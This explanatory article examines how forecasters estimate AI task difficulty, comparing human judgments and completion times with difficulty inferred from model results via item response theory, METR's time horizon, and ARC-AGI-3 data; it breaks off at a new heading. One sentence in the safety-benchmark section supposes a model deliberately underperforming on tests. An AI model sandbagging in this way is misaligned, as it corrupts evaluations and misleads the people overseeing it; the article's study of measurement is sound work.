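# Estimating task difficulty from machine performance instead of human judgment

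## Two ways to say how hard a task is

In forecasting AI capabilities, a task's difficulty is its position on a scale that also measures the ability of AI models. A forecaster needs to know both difficulty and ability to predict when an AI system will first break into a well-defended network or carry out a month of research alone. Ability rises with each generation of models, and testers measure it by running each new model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The forecaster can extrapolate from these measurements, but getting a date also requires an estimate of the task's difficulty, and an error in that estimate makes the date wrong. For example, if the length of task that models can manage doubles every six months, someone who estimates a task at a quarter of its true length will expect the solution a year too early.

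The task's position is the harder one to estimate. Most tasks that interest forecasters are ones no model has done yet, so there are no machine results to use. People have done these tasks, or similar ones, for years, so forecasters have relied on human difficulty, assuming that what is harder for a person is also harder for a machine. The alternative is to infer difficulty only from which models succeed at which tasks.

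### Opinions, success rates and times

"Hard for humans" can refer to an opinion, a success rate or a completion time. Opinions, or human-judged difficulty, are the easiest to collect because nobody has to attempt the task. For example, a teacher assigns a question to a school grade, an expert marks it easy, medium or hard, or a benchmark's maker says that it requires a doctorate. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ratings that researchers have applied to questions for language models. One of them is Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, from recall up to evaluation.

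A success rate is measured by having people try the task, so it depends on who they are and how the rate is calculated. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few examples. More than 400 people took part in its trials, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports three figures: expert panels solved 100% of the tasks, the average individual scored 60%, and about 75% of those who attempted a given task solved it.

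Human completion time is how long people with the relevant skill take to do a task. It measures performance in a familiar unit, but it also varies with the choice of people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the repairs compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Estimates of completion time are opinions rather than measurements. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR found that these estimates were shorter than the times its contractors took, especially for the easiest repairs.

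### A test that was easy for people

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, wanted games that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed in full at first sight. The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that every game has human solvers, though plenty of people failed at particular games. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

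When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score depends on how efficiently a model plays, not just on how many games it wins. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides a typical human's action count by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 earns 1%. This rule heavily penalizes inefficient play, but the model also won few games. In a five-level game, finishing only the deliberately easy first level as efficiently as people do already earns 6.7%.

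Completion time would have given a forecaster little warning of this. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model that scored 0.50%, could complete about half of the software tasks that take people 4 hours and 50 minutes. The games are not software work, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between five hours and eight minutes is large.

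It then closed within about half a year. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats this score as the one to compare across companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI had already reported the effect of such settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A task's difficulty for a model therefore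 depends on the set-up as well as the model, and a score near zero can reflect either.

The specialists who built the test also misjudged what would stay hard for AI. ARC Prize says that before the launch they expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more actions than a person. But with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC-AGI-3's designers looked for games on which people and machines would differ. Their success shows that the order of difficulty can differ between people and machines, but measurements on ordinary tasks are needed to show how often it does.

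### Taking the order from the models

If human rankings of difficulty are unreliable for machines, the obvious correction is to rank tasks by how machines perform on them. This ranking starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item (a single task or question that a model passes or fails). Each cell shows whether the model passed the item. Here is an invented example.

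| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Model 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Model 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The table ranks the items from A, the easiest, to D, the hardest, without anyone having to read them, and it also ranks the models. Real matrices are less tidy, since weak models pass some items that strong ones fail. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together from such data. The result is machine-derived difficulty. One limit is that the table places D above C without showing whether the next model will solve D or whether it will remain unsolved for ten years.

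Kordi and colleagues built matrices of this kind for six well-known benchmarks, using existing results from a public leaderboard for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. They were studying whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones, and suspected that earlier studies had contradicted one another partly because those studies relied on human labels. Language models fail at some things that people find easy, such as counting, and a label like "grade 8" is coarse and expensive to collect at scale. A single model's confidence would be a poor substitute, since it often doesn't match the model's actual ability. Pooling results from thousands of models evens out the peculiarities of each.

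The first objection is that forecasts are about future models, which may fail at different tasks than past models did. Kordi and colleagues tested this by sorting each benchmark's items into ten groups by machine-derived difficulty, then running models from the Qwen3 family, which weren't used to estimate the difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the order held for new models. This is a mild test of the objection, because the new models were also language models answering the same kinds of question.

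*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark stayed below 20% from 2019 until 2024. Over those years, language models grew enormously and improved on most other tests. Scores jumped when OpenAI released o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the jump to this method and notes that models without it still do poorly. A response matrix from 2023 would have correctly placed these puzzles among the hardest tasks for the models of the day, but nothing in it would have suggested that one change of method would make them much easier for models. Human completion time would have misled in the other direction, because people need only about 30 seconds per puzzle, which suggests that models would solve them early.

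Companies can also lower an item's machine-derived difficulty by training models for it. The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or design, to its first two benchmarks. As evidence, it cites that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned them. Such training doesn't change how hard an item is for humans, but it makes machine-derived difficulty depend on what the developers of the next models choose to work on.

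### METR's time horizon

The main alternative to this approach is METR's, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it and uses machine performance only to measure the ability of models. Many forecasters rely on the resulting benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers it the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

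Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from 1 second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script in a list of file names takes 3 seconds, and speeding up a financial program with custom graphics-card code takes 8 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the difficulty rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps a few very slow attempts from dominating. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

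To turn these results into one number per model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty on this curve. For example, if a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.7, with logarithms to base 2, a 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon and the chance of success is σ(1.4), or 80%. The chance falls to 20% for a four-hour task,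 which is two doublings above the horizon, and to 6% for a 16-hour task. With a slope of 1.4, the same model would complete 94% of the 15-minute tasks.

The paper found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

The same S-curve appears in IRT, and METR's researchers describe their method as inverting it. IRT estimates the difficulty of each item from the test takers' results. METR fixes difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans, and uses it to predict the models' results. Adding other models to the data therefore doesn't change a model's horizon, though it can change an IRT ability score. The larger gain for forecasting is that a task can be placed on the scale before any model can do it. A 30-hour task, for example, has a position as soon as one person has finished it. *Interpreting the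 METR Time Horizons Post* points out that ordinary benchmarks cannot forecast the AIs of 2027 or 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that human completion time predicts machine failure because AI agents often have the knowledge for each step but go wrong in stringing many steps together, so longer tasks offer more chances to fail. Across the suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But Kwa and colleagues say that individual tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. In the repository experiment, maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while the models failed in all 30 runs.

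Human completion times also involve more judgment than they appear to. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. The measured times come only from successful attempts, and because fewer than half of the human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, they probably understate the difficulty.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark results may establish which of two models is better but not by how much, and a forecast that extends a trend needs the distances between models. METR uses the logarithm of human time as its scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that scale by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using IRT and a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks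 that take them 30 minutes, and rose almost in proportion to log time elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR still measures task difficulty by how long a task takes humans, even as its tasks have become longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far beyond those of the original suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Human time alone would not distinguish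 such a task from a coding task of the same length that can be checked automatically. When the human time is itself an estimate, the measure of difficulty still depends on human judgment.

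## How item response theory infers difficulty from successes and failures

Item response theory replaces METR's human times with an unknown difficulty for each item. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(pass) = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the AI model taking the test, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model passes it half the time. The chance of passing rises to 73% for a model one point above that level and 95% for a model three points above, and falls to 27% for a model one point below.

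The Rasch model gives every item the same slope, so if one item is harder than another for some model, it is harder for all of them. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each item its own discrimination, *a*:

P(pass) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

A high *a* means the chance of success rises sharply as ability passes the item's difficulty. A model one point above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if *a* is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5.

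When items differ in discrimination, which of two items is harder can depend on the model's ability. Suppose item X has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, while item Y has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5. A model with ability −1 passes X 2% of the time and Y 38% of the time. A model with ability 3 passes X 98% of the time and Y only 82%, although X has the higher difficulty. Difficulty, *b*, is only the ability at which a model has even odds of passing, so a forecaster who wants to predict when models will pass 90% of the time also needs the discrimination. The ability required for 90% is 2.1 on X and 4.4 on Y, so models will reach that rate much later on Y, despite its lower difficulty.

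Real items differ in slope. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal slopes on all eight.

Multiple-choice questions raise another problem, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing parameter, *c*, which puts a floor under the curve:

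P(pass) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Without this floor, lucky guesses by weak models make a hard question look easier than it is. On the eight safety benchmarks, where models write free answers, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the extra parameter was worth including for at most one. A four-parameter version also lowers the ceiling on the probability of success, for items that even very strong models sometimes miss.

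The ceiling helps identify wrong answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 language models on seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models agreed less often with the official answer. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of their top 200 suspects had a wrong key, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgments of several strong models. The two-parameter model has no ceiling to lower, so it treats such items as very difficult or barely discriminating. A high machine-derived difficulty can therefore result from a wrong answer key.

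### Fitting the curves to a response matrix

Fitting starts from the likelihood, the probability that the formula gives to the observed results. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and an unknown difficulty, and three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 attempt it. The first two fail and the third passes. If the difficulty were 0, the chance of this outcome would be 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.88, or 12%. If it were 1, the chance would be 27%. The likelihood peaks at 33% for a difficulty of about 1.8, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. But a difficulty of 3 still has a likelihood of 23%, so an estimate from only three models is imprecise.

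In practice the abilities are unknown as well. The likelihood of a whole response matrix is the product of the probabilities of all its cells, and the fit has to find abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this product large. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this by alternating:

1. Start with rough guesses for every ability and every item.
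2. Hold the items fixed and find the best ability for each model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
4. Rescale the numbers to a standard zero and unit, and repeat until they stop changing.

The procedure can return a solution that isn't the best one, because the formula multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability. Researchers can check for this by running the procedure from several starting guesses.

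Estimating everything at once in this way is called joint maximum likelihood. Educational testing has traditionally used marginal maximum likelihood instead. This method assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, averages over that curve to estimate the items, and then scores the test takers. It works well for a school exam with thousands of pupils and at most a hundred questions. AI benchmarks, by contrast, have many items and few test takers, whose abilities may not follow a bell curve.

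Both methods return a single best value for each difficulty. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead draws many sets of plausible values, in proportion to how probable each set is given the data, and the spread of the draws shows the uncertainty. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) notes that the computation MCMC needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, which makes it impractical with millions of responses. Variational inference is a faster approximation that gives each unknown its own simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and adjusts these until together they match the distribution MCMC draws from as closely as they can. The software library *py-irt* (2022) uses this method to fit models to large AI datasets.

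MCMC and variational inference also need priors, which are distributions describing how plausible each value is before any data come in. Maximum-likelihood fits often need them too. For example, a plain maximum-likelihood fit would fail on the small invented table in the previous section. All three models pass item A, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's difficulty falls towards minus infinity. It also keeps rising as D's difficulty increases towards infinity, because all three models fail D. Items B and C separate the models perfectly, so the fit keeps improving as their slopes get steeper. A prior prevents this by making extreme values less probable. However, the estimated difficulty of an item such as D then depends mostly on the prior, which is a serious weakness when the tasks of interest are ones no model has solved.

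### A scale without a zero or a unit

Even a perfect fit leaves the numbers partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps between them unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also changes nothing. No amount of data can choose between these versions, and statisticians call such a scale unidentified. (In the Rasch model the fixed slope settles the unit, but the zero is still free.)

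Researchers resolve this by convention. Land and Bikel, for example, push the mean of the models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model two standard deviations above the mean then has an even chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 2. The mean covers only the models in that fit, so if someone adds twenty stronger models and fits again, the mean rises and the item's difficulty number drops, although the item hasn't changed. A forecaster who compares difficulties from two such fits could mistake the shift for progress.

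To put two fits on one scale, researchers need models or items that appear in both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compares two versions of METR's task suite using the seven models that had a time horizon on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the size of the unit seems to have changed between versions. Seven models are too few to measure this change precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the unit would take about 31 shared models.

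The distances on the scale also depend on the choice of S-shaped curve. If we stretched the top half of the ability scale and redrew every item's curve to match, the predicted passes and failures would stay the same. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity is arbitrary. IRT gives distances between models, which a ranking does not, but "one point" means the same thing at the bottom and the top of the scale only because the formula defines it that way. Under another definition, a straight line through past abilities could become a curve, which would change the forecast date.

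### Why raw pass rates mislead

An item's pass rate, the share of models that pass it, is much easier to compute than an IRT difficulty estimate, and it is a good guide to difficulty if every model has tried every item. In that case, the Rasch model orders the items exactly as their pass rates do and adds only the spacing between them. The two-parameter model can change the order somewhat because its estimates also depend on which models passed.

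An item's pass rate is an unreliable measure of its difficulty when different models try different items. This is normal in AI, because developers stop running new models on tests that have become too easy and rarely run old models on new tests. Missing results can also depend on the type of model. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, 26 had a METR time horizon, and all 26 were closed systems, whose developers don't release the weights.

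Here is an example with three tasks, all with a discrimination of 1, and four models. The cells show each model's chance of passing.

| Model's ability | Task with difficulty 0 | Task with difficulty 0.5 | Task with difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 18% | not run |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | not run |
| 1 | not run | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | not run | 82% | 73% |
| Expected pass rate | 38% | 50% | 62% |

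Going by pass rates, the hardest task looks like the easiest, simply because only the two strong models tried it.

The middle task lets us correct the error. All four models tried it, and the strong pair passed far more often (72% on average, against 28% for the weak pair), so the two pairs differ in ability. The strong pair did worse on the right-hand task than on the middle one, so the right-hand task must be harder. The weak pair did better on the left-hand task than on the middle one, so the left-hand task must be easier. IRT makes the same comparisons across all the cells at once.

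Without the middle task, the correction would be impossible. Raising the abilities of the strong pair and the difficulty of their task by the same amount would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so each group would have its own arbitrary zero on the scale. In real data, a single shared task links the groups only weakly, because each model's result on it may be just one pass or one failure.

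### From human test takers to machines

For most of its history, IRT was applied only to human test takers. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) replaced them with neural networks because human responses are expensive to collect. Human studies usually cover at most about 100 items, whereas a neural network's training set can have hundreds of thousands, and paying a thousand people to answer all of them would be too expensive. Other researchers had already used IRT in machine learning, but Lalor and colleagues showed in detail how responses from many neural networks could replace human responses.

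They trained 1,000 small networks for each of two language tasks. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was to decide whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. To make the networks' answers differ, the researchers varied how much training data each network saw and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones. The resulting networks ranged from poor to good. The difficulties estimated from their answers agreed only partly with those estimated from human answers.

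The team also checked whether variational inference could replace marginal maximum likelihood, which was too slow for this much data. On an existing set of human answers, the two methods' difficulty estimates typically differed by about 0.16 points, which is small on a scale where one point moves the chance of success from 50% to 73%. However, that comparison used around a thousand test takers, and later work has had far fewer.

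Lalor and colleagues could create as many test takers as they wanted, with any spread of ability, but researchers who study today's language models have to use the models that exist. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards based on the two-parameter model in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*. Kang (2026) writes in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that Rodriguez and colleagues extended the approach to whole benchmarks, estimating the ability of the systems together with the difficulty and discrimination of each question. Rodriguez and colleagues also used a ceiling parameter to filter out questions that no system could be expected to solve.

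*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses estimated difficulties to decide which items to give a model. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model with MCMC to public results from 102 language models on six benchmarks. To test a new model, their method starts with an estimate of its ability, picks the item that would be most informative about a model at that level, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. A weak model therefore gets easier items than a strong one.

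Fisher information measures how much an item helps estimate a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it equals *a*² × P × (1 − P), where *a* is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing, so it is largest when that chance is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, an item five points harder than the model's ability gives about 38 times less information than one at the model's own level. The same formula applies to estimating an item's difficulty, so a model that is far too weak for an item gives almost no information about its difficulty beyond the fact that it's out of reach. A hundred failures by weak models can provide less information than three attempts by models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

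Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the ability scores carry over to other tests. They estimated models' ranks from one benchmark and compared them with the ranks on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten items per benchmark, an earlier method of choosing items was off by 20.0 places on average, while their method was off by 10.1. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, their method beat random selection with one fiftieth as many items. They attribute the better predictions mainly to the IRT scoring, and the steadier scores to the choice of items. This is evidence that the estimates reflect more than the quirks of particular questions, though the models tested were partly trained versions of six fairly small systems, much less capable than frontier models.

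### Too few models, too unevenly spread

The number of test takers is the main practical limit. A benchmark may have thousands of items, but each item's difficulty can be estimated only from the models that have attempted it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, fits the two-parameter model to results from 29 AI models. If one model's result on an item changes, the item's pass rate moves by 1/29, or more than three percentage points.

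Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same models repeatedly reduces the noise in each model's result but doesn't add independent test takers. They suggest also using the probabilities that some systems report for each option on a multiple-choice question, since a 90% probability on the right answer is more informative than a bare pass. In their simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only passes and failures. But this gain is hardest to get for the models that matter most in a forecast, because some companies don't expose the probabilities and models that reason at length before answering often have no directly comparable number to report.

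Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of these limits in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real benchmark item, so they simulated data for which they could set the true values. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimators across 18,000 simulated conditions.

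The four estimators were marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator. The last comes from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and trains a network with two branches, one for the AI models' abilities and one for the items' parameters. Jiang and colleagues checked whether each estimator could finish the computation, and how well it recovered the models' ranking, their predicted performance and the items' characteristics.

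They found that the classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could handle the size, but gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities can be lopsided, or clustered with gaps between the clusters. We would expect this of real AI models, because a few companies' latest releases sit close together at the top and many small open models sit well below. If an item's difficulty falls in the gap, hardly any models have abilities close to it.

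These failures are more worrying because the simulated data came from IRT models. Even with the correct formulas, the number and spread of the test takers could make the estimates wrong. With real data, the formula may be wrong as well.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar instability in real responses. They split their models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Priors help a lot, but even with close to a hundred models in each half, a good part of an item's estimated discrimination was due to chance.

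Kang's simulation from May 2026 is much more favourable to IRT. It compares the two-parameter model with simple averaging when many cells of the response matrix are empty. In one of its four scenarios, eight security products face six kinds of attack, from port scans to operations by nation-states, and a third of the combinations are missing. One weak product faces only the easy attacks, and the best product faces mostly hard ones. The ranking from averaging had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 means identical order, while IRT recovered the true order. In all four scenarios, IRT also recovered the true order of the items' difficulties.

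Kang then varied the share of missing cells and the range of difficulty over 150 combinations. In the worst case, with 70% of cells missing and weak systems tested mainly on easy items, the correlation for averaging fell to 0.24, while the correlation for IRT never dropped below 0.99. When the missing cells were random, the correlation for averaging stayed at 0.77 or above. Most of the error in averaging therefore comes from testing strong systems mainly on hard items and weak systems on easy ones, as in the example with three tasks.

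Kang's results conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues less than they seem to. Kang generated the data with the same two-parameter model that the method then fitted, and acknowledges that this favours IRT. In the four scenarios, the simulated systems also made between 200 and 1,000 attempts at each item, so the success rate in each cell was within a few percentage points of the true probability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had one response per cell, and METR has about eight runs per task. Kang's simulation is good evidence that averages mislead when coverage is uneven, but it is much less informative about how precisely IRT can estimate the difficulty of an item that a few dozen models have each tried once.

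### Independent items and a single ability

Multiplying the cells' probabilities together to get the likelihood is valid only if the results are independent given ability and difficulty. Ordinary features of benchmarks break this assumption. If ten questions refer to the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten. The fit then counts one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

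Models can also depend on one another. Many are variants of the same base model, or learned from another model's outputs, and share its weaknesses. Twenty variants that fail an item for the same reason make it look hard, but they provide little more evidence than one model would. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing 114 models so that no two had closely matching patterns of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their own error estimates would not correct for related models. The thousands of models on a public leaderboard, such as those Kordi and colleagues used, may therefore provide far fewer independent measurements of difficulty than their number suggests.

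The standard formulas also give each model a single ability, so a model that improves enough to pass hard mathematics items should also improve on every other item in the same fit, by an amount that depends on the item's slope. Scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark jumped suddenly after years of progress on other tests, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability.

The assumption seems to hold roughly on capability benchmarks. Land and Bikel estimated separate abilities for different parts of their collection and found that reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, did better on judging preferences and worse on factual questions than their overall ability implied. These deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a scale where the standard deviation between models is 1. Hofmann and colleagues got better results by fitting a single ability to each of their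 six benchmarks separately than by fitting one ability, or several at once, to all six together. Separate fits put items from different benchmarks, such as a mathematics test and a common-sense test, on different scales, so their difficulties can't be compared directly.

A single ability score can be a poor summary of how AI models perform on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave every AI model eight ability scores. For the 134 AI models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between scores. One trait explained 47% of the variation between AI models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

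They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness shows the problem most clearly. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and scores on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. These correlations were negative because a model that refuses more of everything scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

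A single-ability fit of all eight benchmarks would have trouble placing the OR-Bench-Hard items. If "ability" mostly meant a readiness to refuse, models with higher ability would fail these items more often. The two-parameter model can't represent that downward slope because it keeps *a* above zero, so the closest it could get is a nearly flat curve. Such a curve can cross 50% almost anywhere, so the difficulty estimate would mean very little.

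Safety benchmarks are an extreme case, since they measure how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on capability benchmarks usually correlate strongly with one another. The number of traits is less certain than the 77% figure suggests, because one of their checks supported two rather than three. The trait names are the researchers' own labels for patterns in the data. Behaviour also matters for capability tests, because a model that deliberately underperformed would make the items it failed look harder than they are.

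## How far machine-derived difficulty departs from human judgment

If models struggled with the same items as people, a forecaster could ask a teacher to rate difficulty instead of using a response matrix. Researchers usually compare the two difficulty orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Suppose we pick two items at random and guess that the one people find harder is also harder for models. If both sets of difficulties roughly follow bell curves, we would be right about 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, 67% with 0.5 and 86% with 0.9, compared with 50% by chance.

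### School grades and expert ratings

In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues made the largest comparison, fitting a separate Rasch model to each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks range from 756 to 12,032 items. ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, has grade-school science questions. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH has competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. BBH collects reasoning tasks that were particularly hard for language models, and MuSR has questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

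The researchers also tried more flexible IRT models, but the estimates were unstable. Under the four-parameter model, questions that no model could answer ended up near the middle of the difficulty scale, because either a low ceiling on the chance of success or high difficulty can account for constant failure. The Rasch ranking was very stable, and refitting it with a random quarter of the models gave a correlation of at least 0.998 with the original ranking. Wrong answer keys don't explain the ranking, since the team found only five wrong labels in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of the group.

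Some of the human measures of difficulty are judgments: school grades, expert ratings, Bloom's taxonomy, and a similar scale called Depth of Knowledge. The others are features of the text that people often take as signs of difficulty, such as the length of the question or answer and the number of steps in the solution.

The judgments were almost useless for predicting machine-derived difficulty. On ARC, every measure had a weak positive correlation with it, while on MMLU-Pro most had none or a negative one. Questions at each school level were spread almost evenly from the easiest for models to the hardest. Across the benchmarks, most correlations were smaller than 0.3 in either direction, and the highest ones came from features of the text:

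| Benchmark | Feature | Correlation with machine-derived difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

None of these features predicts difficulty on every benchmark. Problems with more steps are harder for models in GSM8K, but step count doesn't help predict difficulty in MATH. Answer length predicts difficulty fairly well in MATH, but the relationship reverses in MMLU-Pro.

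The disagreement is large for some individual items. One ARC question, labelled third grade, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that the ball speeds up. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong. One wrong option, that the ball keeps the same speed and direction, resembles the textbook rule for a ball with no force on it. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest tenth.

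In MMLU-Pro, too, some high-school questions are harder for models than some college questions. A high-school question about the smallest sample needed for an election poll is among the hardest. The formula gives 1,536.64, which must be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. A college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another is among the easiest. It mainly requires knowing the name for that class of enzyme, which models have probably seen often in training.

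These labels record the grade a question was meant for, and the study did not test the ball question on third-graders. The labels are also coarse, but that explains little of the disagreement. If experts sorted items into three equal groups that perfectly followed the machine-derived order, the correlation would still be 0.94.

### Measured human performance

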